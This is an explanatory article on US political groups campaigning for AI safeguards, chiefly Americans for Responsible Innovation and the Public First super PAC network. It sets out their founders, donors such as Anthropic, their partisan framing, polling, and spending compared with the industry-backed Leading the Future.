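# Bipartisan AI safety groups in US politics: Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Public First super PACs

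## The groups, their founders and the partisan label they answer

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Public First network are US political organizations that campaign for government safeguards on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, started ARI in late 2023 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. ARI does policy advocacy in Washington. In November 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started Public First, which spends money on elections. Both groups present AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, as a bipartisan cause. Their chief opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light regulation and gets most of its money from technology investors and the president of OpenAI.

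A bipartisan group draws its leaders, allies or favored candidates from both parties, but it may still take one party's side, which a nonpartisan group does not do. For example, a group with one Democratic and one Republican leader is bipartisan even if it spends most of its money on one party.

### The charge that AI safety belongs to the left

Trump administration officials made the partisan charge in October 2025, during a public quarrel with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols, and had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

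Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, extended the criticism from one company to the effective altruism and AI safety lobby, which he argued had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where money does the most good. Some of them prioritize preventing catastrophes, including those caused by AI, over more immediate causes.

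In November Sacks went further and blamed effective altruist billionaires for public distrust of AI itself. He said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture that distrust. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of AI risk groups to a few donors. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organization of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its spokesperson replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks and that it supported nonpartisan work, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, though the poll gives very little evidence of what caused the difference.

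The wording changes with the audience. Later that month Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future, called Alex Bores a pawn of effective altruism rather than left-wing, Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had sponsored an AI safety bill, was running for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where "left-wing" would do little damage, and Vlasto had himself worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader.

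In April 2026 the *Washington Examiner* revived the "left" label for Republican readers in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), which criticized two other safety groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Both were lobbying for bills that Republican legislators had introduced in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The article cited the groups' staff and funding. Encode's founder had said in 2023 that its main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the liberal billionaire who founded eBay. The Secure AI Project was run by a veteran of Open Philanthropy. Both groups responded that they worked with legislators of both parties.

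Some of this is accurate. A small set of donors does pay for a large share of AI safety work, and Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor. But the red-state bills are evidence against the claim that the donors' politics carry over into the policy, since the bills would have companies publish safety plans and Republicans put their names to them. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack on a different group called Humans First, however, treats that group's "bipartisan movement" as a disguise for the effective altruist left. On that view, a Republican co-founder only makes the disguise more convincing, so no choice of leaders could refute the charge.

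The label matters because of how Congress passes laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that Republicans on paper had enough Senate votes to pass it without any Democrats. But 17 Republican governors signed a letter against the provision, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri fought it from early on, and all but one Republican senator eventually joined every Democrat in opposing it.

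So Republicans decided the outcome, and they would probably have found it harder to break with their leaders over something they saw as a Democratic project. Republican support is even more necessary for a law that imposes safety rules, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and then the president's signature.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI predates most of this dispute. As under secretary of the Army, Carson came to think that AI would transform warfare. The arrival of ChatGPT later persuaded him to build a team that could advise Congress and federal agencies on AI's civilian effects. Carson and Gastfriend (2024) launched the group publicly on March 6, 2024, in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. They promised "bipartisan advocacy" on current harms such as algorithmic bias, on national security, and on emerging risks.

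ARI based its first proposals on rules from other industries. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*, it wanted an oversight board for AI audits, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of public companies. It also wanted "know your customer" checks, of the kind banks use, on anyone who rents US cloud computers to train AI models. These proposals are not obviously left-wing, though Axios noted that the approach built on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

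The group's people leaned somewhat toward the Democrats. Carson is a Democrat, and Doug Calidas, the group's liaison to Congress, had worked for Senators Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar. Carson pointed to the Republicans and libertarians on the board as evidence of broad support. Gastfriend, who provided the seed money with Carson, is an effective altruist.

ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit. It may also do campaign work as long as that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). It does not have to disclose its donors to the public.

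Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names some of its donors on its page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, but doesn't give amounts. It lists three organizations, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as well as individuals, including both founders and their spouses. ARI says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from entities outside the United States, and that it operates independently of its donors.

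That rule protects ARI against the suspicion that it works for an AI company, but not against the charge of partisanship, because two of the three organizations on the list are the ones critics name when they call AI safety a project of the left. The founders' 2024 letter mentioned only individual donors, so the foundation money has, if anything, made ARI easier to attack as partisan.

### Leading the Future and the answer to it

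Leading the Future, the first of the election groups, launched in August 2025 to oppose tougher AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. Its leaders, Vlasto and the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, said "a vast force out there" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both earlier supported the moratorium on state laws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025).

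The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's election fund, which helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. According to the commentator danieleth in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the committee buys advertisements for candidates friendly to the industry and against those who are not, but the advertisements are about health care or inflation and never mention crypto or AI. The method doesn't require persuading voters of anything about the technology, because it works by showing politicians that opposing the industry could lose them an election.

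Carson and Stewart announced Public First in the last week of November 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future, which had already picked Bores as its first target. They aimed to raise $50 million. "This isn't a partisan issue", Stewart said in the press release, which Slashdot quoted in *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*.

Stewart brought Republican credentials that ARI's founders lacked. An Air Force veteran, he had served in Congress for over a decade and sat on the House's "Weaponization" committee and its China task force. On October 15, 2025, about six weeks before the launch, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had made him chair of its new AI team. The team also included Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. In *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said that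 the team's approach took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan. Krishnan, who had placed the AI safety lobby on the left that October, co-wrote the plan.

Anonymous sources soon told *The New York Times* that Omidyar, Moskovitz and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were involved in the new venture, along with donors loosely tied to effective altruism. A representative denied that Moskovitz or his philanthropic organizations were funding it, as Gizmodo reported in *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*.

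### One nonprofit and three super PACs

At the launch, "Public First" was the name of a nonprofit with two election committees beside it. The network is now headed by Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) like ARI, with three super PACs under it. The super PAC now called Public First can support candidates of either party, Jobs and Democracy PAC is for Democrats, and Defending Our Values is for Republicans. Carson leads the Democratic committee and Stewart the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a tracker of technology money in politics.

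A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or a party, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. It makes independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines these as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a named candidate and that no candidate, campaign or party has requested or helped to plan.

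Donors can fund the network in two ways. A donor who gives to Public First Action can stay anonymous. The nonprofit can spend the gift on lobbying or advertisements about AI policy, or pass it to a super PAC, whose FEC report then lists "Public First Action" as the donor. A donor who gives directly to a super PAC is named in its report. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the first route because Public First Action asks AI companies for openness that it does not practice itself. Tax rules limit this route somewhat because campaign work cannot be the nonprofit's primary activity, so it cannot give all its money to super PACs.

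The groups have a separate committee for each party for practical reasons. A Republican donor who wants AI safeguards but refuses to help elect Democrats can give to Defending Our Values. A gift to the nonprofit would not avoid the problem, because the nonprofit funds both sides. Candidates have a similar worry. Federal law requires an advertisement to name the committee that paid for it, and an opponent in a Republican primary could attack a candidate whose sponsor also campaigns for Democrats. Separate committees also suit the Fairshake method. If the advertisements are about whatever moves primary voters, those for Republicans will often contradict those for Democrats, and it helps if they carry different names.

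Leading the Future has the same reasons and almost the same design.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Lead super PAC | Public First | Leading the Future |
| Democratic arm | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Republican arm | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Leaders | Carson (Democrat), Stewart (Republican) | Vlasto (worked for Democrats), Moffatt (worked for Republicans) |
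| Main direction of transfers | From the nonprofit to the super PACs | From the lead super PAC to the party arms and the nonprofit |

The last row shows the main structural difference. Leading the Future raises its money through a super PAC, so FEC reports list the people and companies that fund its election spending, whereas Public First Action can keep its donors private.

Nothing in the table makes one network more bipartisan than the other. Leading the Future called itself the AI industry's first "comprehensive, bipartisan effort" in its launch release, which Georgia CEO carried as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026 it gave its Democratic and Republican arms exactly $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta also has a group for each party, Forge the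 Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). An industry that wants favorable votes from whoever wins has good reason to fund both parties, and the Campaign Legal Center found in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies and investors back sympathetic candidates regardless of party.

The networks disagree most sharply about preemption. Leading the Future wants one federal framework that would override stricter state rules. Public First Action has fought attempts to preempt state laws, although Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive approach.

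## What Carson, Stewart and their groups say about keeping both parties on board

Carson and Stewart have often said that AI safety should be a cause for both parties, but the claim has changed. In 2024, Carson used "bipartisan" to describe a way of working with Congress. By the time Public First launched in late 2025, he was also making a claim about voters, and by mid-2026 he was making one about which politicians should be afraid.

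### The public statements

In ARI's March 2024 launch letter, Carson and Gastfriend listed a "broad and bipartisan approach" among the group's advantages, along with its independence and its experienced team.

On May 22, 2024, ARI held a forum at the US Capitol, where Carson spoke with two Republican senators, Todd Young and Joni Ernst, and three Democratic House members, Ted Lieu, Jim Himes and Don Beyer. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum* (Gastfriend, 2024) quoted Himes as putting a federal data privacy law first. Beyer hoped Congress would write parts of President Biden's executive order on AI into law, while Ernst wanted guardrails that would not "hinder the opportunities of the future". ARI brought senior members of both parties together, but their priorities differed, and the forum did not commit any of them to a policy.

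During the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, Carson said that voters "have serious concerns about AI's impact" and supported the states' safeguards (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*). In their press release announcing Public First that November, he and Stewart cited polls showing "overwhelming voter support for guardrails", as quoted by Slashdot. When the group launched, Carson also said, "This issue is one that transcends party labels", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*, which drew on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

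Carson expressed a hope when he said on The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* in March 2026 that "AI should not be a partisan issue". Stewart was more definite in a June 30 release, which Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. He said that protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues".

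Carson went further in that release, saying that for leaders "the political risk is no longer championing AI safety", but ignoring the public's demand for it. He said this a week after Alex Bores, whom the network had backed heavily, lost his primary. The release announced a fundraising total, so his statement is better read as encouragement to donors and politicians than as a finding about voters.

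### The argument for working with both parties

Taken together, these statements amount to an argument with four parts:

1. Voters in both parties want safeguards on AI.
2. The issue has not yet become part of either party's identity.
3. A federal safety law needs votes from both parties.
4. Industry money can frighten politicians away from safeguards, so supporters in each party need money on their side.

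Both founders say most voters agree with them. Stewart told the Deseret News in June 2026 that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Carson said his side had $50 million and "85% of the public sentiment", while the other side had $100 million and the remaining 15%.

They say less about how the issue could become partisan, so the "not yet" is an inference. But Carson has thought about the general problem. After losing a 2004 Senate race in Oklahoma, he wrote an essay about a Baptist church there, arguing that the culture war was about "modernity itself" and not merely particular policies or bills, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). If he is right, once an issue becomes part of party identity, it is very hard to separate the two.

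A reader commenting on Slashdot's report of the launch objected that most Republicans would follow Trump if he came out against AI safeguards. The moratorium fight is some evidence against this. Carson recalled on The Chuck Toddcast that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, along with Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had all worked against preemption. But they are politicians and activists with their own views, and ordinary Republican voters may be more willing to follow the president.

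The need for votes from both parties is also an inference, but a safe one. The Senate's 60-vote threshold all but guarantees it, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

Carson does not think such votes are enough. He told The Chuck Toddcast, for example, that the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill, had overwhelming support among ordinary members of Congress but that its leaders held the bill back after calls from companies like Meta.

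The founders state most clearly that politicians need protection. Carson told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear that "the Death Star" would destroy them for discussing AI policy. He cites crypto as a warning because he thinks super PAC money has made it impossible to oppose that industry. In the June release, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

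The commentator danieleth explained that the protection should work because a candidate with large donors on both sides of an issue can go with the voters. The choice is difficult when voters are on one side and all the large donors are on the other. Public First may not need to match Leading the Future's budget, because the first advertisements in a race, which make a candidate known, do more than later ones.

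This argument works only if voters' concern about AI is limited. If most people chose candidates based on AI policy, a politician would need no protection from Leading the Future. Public First is useful to a candidate whose voters agree about AI but usually vote on other issues.

### How Republicans and Democrats answer pollsters

Stewart's 80/20 figure matches a 2025 Gallup poll, reported by NOTUS, in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. A total like this can hide a party split. For example, if Republicans made up 40% of the sample and accounted for all of the dissent, only half of them would have agreed.

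Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives figures for each party from two other polls:

| Pollster | What people agreed with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| AI Policy Institute | Want regulatory guardrails on AI | 82% | 77% |

Pew asked how people feel, and people can worry about a technology without wanting a law. The AI Policy Institute's question is closer to Carson and Stewart's claim. The institute favors regulation, so it had an interest in the result, but its figures for both parties are close to Gallup's total. The five-point gap between the parties is also very small for a question about government regulation. On this evidence, the claim that voters in both parties want safeguards is true.

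Whether these voters are on Public First's side is less clear. Almost everyone in the dispute favors "guardrails" of some kind. Greg Brockman, one of Leading the Future's main funders, calls his position "AI centrism" and says it supports "thoughtful regulation", according to Raw Story. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both networks back some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. Someone who tells Gallup that safety should come before speed could be content with either platform, so Carson overcounts when he claims 85% of the public for his side.

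The polls also do not measure how much people care. Carson told The Chuck Toddcast in March that many people had concerns about AI but that it was not "top of mind" when they voted, and that his network spent some of its money on changing this. MF Strategies' campaign newsletter, *The Impact*, cited a report in The Verge that most Americans want the government to regulate AI but that the issue isn't changing their votes. By July 17, after most of the primaries the networks had entered, candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

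In June, Carson said that ignoring AI safety had become the political risk, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in March. Support for regulation is broad in both parties but seems shallow.

### What they emphasize to each audience

Carson and Stewart have many reasons for AI safeguards, and they give different ones in different settings. The most contentious is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. It is the concern critics most associate with effective altruism. The table compares six statements the two men made between November 2025 and June 2026.

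| Date | Speaker and setting | Concerns he named | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Carson, launch press release | Children, jobs, national security | One word, "humanity" |
| January 2026 | Carson, interview with Roll Call | Children, discrimination, students' reliance on chatbots | Yes: loss of control of AI |
| March 2026 | Carson, Senate testimony | Families, teenagers, companies' legal liability | No |
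| March 2026 | Carson, The Chuck Toddcast | Surveillance, hiring, personalized prices | Yes: biological weapons |
| June 2026 | Stewart, interview with the Deseret News | Privacy, children, China | Only as "potential threats" that testing would find |
| June 2026 | Stewart, fundraising release | Children, workers, China | No |

Carson, Stewart and their groups bring up children almost everywhere. Carson mentions catastrophic risk more readily than Stewart does, and mainly in long interviews. The launch release, which Urwin quoted at length in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, listed "humanity" last among the things at risk.

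The two entries for March fall in the same week. On the podcast, Carson said that AI companies should have to report whether their models could help create new pathogens, and that the government should forbid the release of any model that could help build a biological weapon. He made neither proposal to the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he talked about parents who could not sue social media companies over harm to their children, and he endorsed a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin to make clear that AI companies do not share the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts. The hearing was about that immunity, which explains much of the difference between his testimony and the podcast. Still, the bill is an example of how easily child safety attracts sponsors from both parties.

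Carson denies that concern about AI's immediate harms conflicts with concern about catastrophic risks. The Road to Accountable AI podcast *Brad Carson* (2025) describes ARI as trying to bridge the two. He told Roll Call that chatbots that mislead children or weaken students' thinking also weaken democratic institutions, and that a country with weaker institutions will find it harder to deal with "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This is a reasonable case for working on both, but voters who join the coalition because of chatbots and children have not necessarily agreed to rules about pathogens.

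The founders also adjust their appeals to each party. In October 2025, before Public First existed, Stewart spoke to the America First Policy Institute's audience about American leadership in AI and "protecting American families and workers". In July 2026, Public First Action started a project to support Republicans and poll conservatives about AI. Axios quoted Stewart as saying, for the project, that AI companies call every guardrail an attack on innovation but "Republicans know better". This goes further than calling the issue nonpartisan, because it presents safeguards as something good Republicans already believe in.

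For Democrats, the companies themselves are the easier target. Carson said on The Chuck Toddcast that in his side's polling of Democratic primary voters, AI companies were even less popular than Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Candidates had arrived at a similar message on their own. Axios reported in a February 20, 2026 newsletter that candidates in both parties were presenting AI as a fight over jobs and corporate power.

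Appealing to worries about China is less reliable, because the other side does it too and a worried voter could agree with either. Carson and Stewart want to keep the best American chips out of China, while Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that groups like theirs would "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence".

### One questionnaire for both parties

The network's appeals differ by party, but its questionnaire for candidates is the same for both. Public First Action announced the questionnaire in February 2026 for people running for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. It covers transparency, protecting children, effects on the workforce, national security risks and protections for whistleblowers, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. It also asks how federal and state policymakers should divide the work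 of governing AI, the question on which the two networks disagree most. The group said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic and find out where candidates stood.

A shared questionnaire treats the parties equally only if the same answers qualify a candidate from either one. The founders have described the standard for their support in different ways. In January Carson told Roll Call that he and Stewart would support candidates who opposed selling the best chips to China and who wanted "reasonable guardrails around AI". In March he described a much lower standard. He said on The Chuck Toddcast that candidates often asked him what they had to believe to earn his support, and that he told them they only had to "believe in having a democratic debate about AI".

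Almost any candidate could meet the March standard. That helps the network find allies in both parties, but it also makes the network's support weak evidence of how a candidate would vote on a particular bill.

Personal connections may also matter. Defending Our Values, the network's Republican super PAC, spent heavily for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress. Stewart told the Deseret News that the committee had interviewed her about AI legislation like any other candidate. Maloy has also worked on the issue, acting as a go-between for Utah legislators and the White House after the administration blocked a state bill on AI risk disclosures.

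Stewart's Republican committee takes no position on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, and Maloy supports them. But on The Chuck Toddcast, Carson described a "data center rebellion" among religious Trump voters in Oklahoma to show that conservatives were worried about AI. So some of the conservative anger he cites is about something the committee does not oppose.

### Humans First and the conservative route

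Another group, Humans First, tried the bipartisan approach and gave it up within weeks. It grew out of conversations in 2025 between Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had worked on Bannon's *War Room* show, and two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches AI risks and lobbies on them. One of those leaders and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to get started, according to Transformer.

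Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan organization with one coalition for the left and one for the right. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, ran the left coalition, and the right coalition's leader was Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair, and the left coalition began to set up separately. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the group.

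In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said of the original plan, "In theory, it was a great idea", but added that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that formal ties to the other side make this difficult. Such ties are probably less of a problem for Public First, which needs donors and effective advertisements, than for Humans First, which needs conservatives who will turn up to a protest.

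Critics on the right call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that only pretends to come from ordinary people, and say effective altruists created it to sell regulation to conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group quoted in the Washington Examiner, said that effective altruists as a movement "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their staff, donors and policies remain Democratic. Critics could make the same accusation against ARI and Public First.

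Kremer replied that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined, that Dustin Moskovitz had not given CAIS money for several years, and that her group had never taken money from him. "I don't know who he is", she said. She told Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier.

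Her reply covers direct gifts, but the critics are right about the group's origins. Moskovitz's philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and CAIS staff then set up Humans First. Kremer said the group had not yet repaid the CAIS loan and declined to give the amount. These origins do not make the group's supporters fake. At a protest that Humans First co-hosted in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Most of them knew little about the group and had come to stop a local data center.

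Becoming openly conservative did not quiet the critics and, in Transformer's view, made them angrier. But it helped Kremer recruit allies close to the president. In May 2026, more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter. They urged the White House to require a government review of the most powerful AI models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

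Like the letter, Stewart wants companies to test models before release, but the letter also asked Trump to approve them, which is stricter than anything Stewart proposes in the statements above. A conservative group could therefore campaign for one of the AI safety movement's more ambitious ideas without Democratic partners. However, the letter sought action from a Republican president, and a law would still need Democratic votes in the Senate.

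## Who paid, and which party's candidates got the money

Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on February 12, and it gave another $20 million in July. Other large donors gave between the two gifts. Axios reported that the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money by June 30 and at most 40% after its second gift.

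Anthropic said that both gifts to Public First Action were for public education and policy work and could not be used "to influence the election of any candidate". The Deseret News missed this condition and wrote that the purpose of the first gift was to elect lawmakers.

The gifts probably help the network's election work anyway. If Anthropic pays for polling and issue advertising, Public First Action can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. The tax rules also let the nonprofit spend more on campaigns when it spends more on education.

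### Gifts from Anthropic's staff and others

Anthropic's chief executive and employees gave their own money to the super PACs, without this restriction. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million from six of them in May and June 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million, researcher Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research, gave $400,000. Four of the six gave between June 8 and June 11, about two weeks before Alex Bores's primary in New York.

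Carson told CNBC that employees of rival companies OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated to the group. The largest individual donor named in the first-quarter filings was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

Anthropic's staff gave heavily to Public First, the network's lead super PAC and the only one not tied to a party. Public First has mostly funded the network's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy. In the first quarter, it sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to the Republican committee, Defending Our Values, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In the second quarter, it raised about $3.4 million and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, Axios reported.

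### The unnamed donors

In April 2026, Transformer inferred that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money came from unnamed donors. Public First Action had sent them that amount, and its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had barred it from using its gift for elections. The inference holds as long as Public First Action kept to the terms of the gift. The transfers that Citation Needed lists through February total almost the same amount, $5.55 million.

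Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, according to Axios. Citation Needed also lists a $3 million transfer on April 16, which, judging by each committee's receipts, went to Defending Our Values. These transfers brought Public First Action's total to roughly $18 million by the end of June, about four-fifths of what the super PACs had received.

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said that the group was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" and that opponents of regulation were trying to buy the election. Cohen, who had given openly, said using a nonprofit to keep donors private "seems pretty standard".

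Transformer agreed that the practice is common in Washington and pointed out gaps in Leading the Future's disclosures. For example, Perplexity is barred from spending on elections as a government contractor, but a legally separate entity, Perplex AI, gave Leading the Future $100,000. Even so, Leading the Future is the more open of the two networks about its election money.

The secrecy also makes it harder for the network to answer the charge of partisanship, because outsiders cannot check whether its large donors come from both parties. For example, no public record could confirm the denial that Dustin Moskovitz is a large donor.

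### The split between Democrats and Republicans

Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, runs Citation Needed's tracker. A copy stored in October 2026 shows $23.3 million in independent expenditures by the network. The network spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats, $6.5 million supporting Republicans, about $0.8 million opposing Republicans and nothing opposing Democrats.

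On these figures, about 70% of the money for candidates went to Democrats. But $13.2 million of it went to Bores alone. Without Bores, the Democratic total falls to $2.4 million:

$15.6 million − $13.2 million = $2.4 million

The Republican total is still $6.5 million, so Republicans now have 73% of the support.

The party figures add up to $22.9 million, which leaves about $0.4 million not assigned to a party. This money was probably for a Democrat, since the tracker shows Jobs and Democracy spending $16 million in all. Readers can check this against an earlier tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), and see how the split changed after June 22.

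| Filings | For Democrats | For Democrats except Bores | For Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| To June 22 | $13.6 million | $2.8 million | About $5 million |
| October copy | $15.6 million | $2.4 million | $6.5 million |
| October copy, with the missing $0.4 million | $16.0 million | $2.8 million | $6.5 million |

The Republican lead outside the Bores race grew in the later filings. Between June and October the network added about $1.8 million for two Republican House candidates, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, and apparently nothing for any Democrat other than Bores. It also spent $740,300 against Singer's Republican opponent, Daniel Franzese. The rest of the money spent against Republicans, $98,000, helped another Republican, Alex Mealer, in a Texas runoff.

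Filings from the last days of the campaign could still change these totals, though probably not by much. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two rival networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge also found that the networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, which matches the trackers' $13.2 million for and $8.1 million against.

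Whether to include the Bores money depends on the question. It matters for working out which party benefited, but one race is weak evidence of how the network usually chooses candidates. The two trackers together show the network supporting eight Republicans and five Democrats. In Texas it supported candidates of both parties, while Leading the Future had spent only on Republicans there by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

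These totals leave out some of the network's spending. In California, Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democrat running for the House. The trackers' figure of zero for spending against Democrats is therefore true only of the network's own super PACs. Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, and the October copy shows spending in 14.

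### The $15 million Republican campaign

The largest omission is the project for Republicans that Public First Action announced on July 17, 2026. The group committed $15 million, starting with more than $7 million in advertising. Axios reported that the first ads featured Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida.

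The $15 million is a budget that includes polling, while the tracker counts election spending that committees have reported. If all of the $15 million counted as support for Republicans, their total would be $21.5 million, against about $16 million for Democrats, which would reverse the split even with Bores included. This comparison leaves out anything the nonprofit spends on advertisements about Democrats.

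The project's purpose is also somewhat unclear. Axios described it as supporting Republican candidates in the midterms, while *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as an effort to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Anthropic's money could pay for building that support but not for backing candidates. Anthropic made its second gift within a week of the project's announcement, but this doesn't show that its money paid for the project.

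### Whether the advertisements mention AI

In February, Public First Action ran an advertisement in Tennessee that praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, for the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second bill would write into law the president's call for a national AI framework. Axios noted that this call came in an executive order aimed at state AI laws, so the group was praising a bill connected to the preemption it usually fights. Carson could defend this, since he accepts preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, but only if the bill's safeguards are strong enough to replace what the states would lose.

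That month Defending Our Values also spent about $250,000 on television advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced AI chips from foreign adversaries. Federal filings list an advertisement's cost and the candidate it supports, but not its message, so they do not show whether these advertisements discussed chips.

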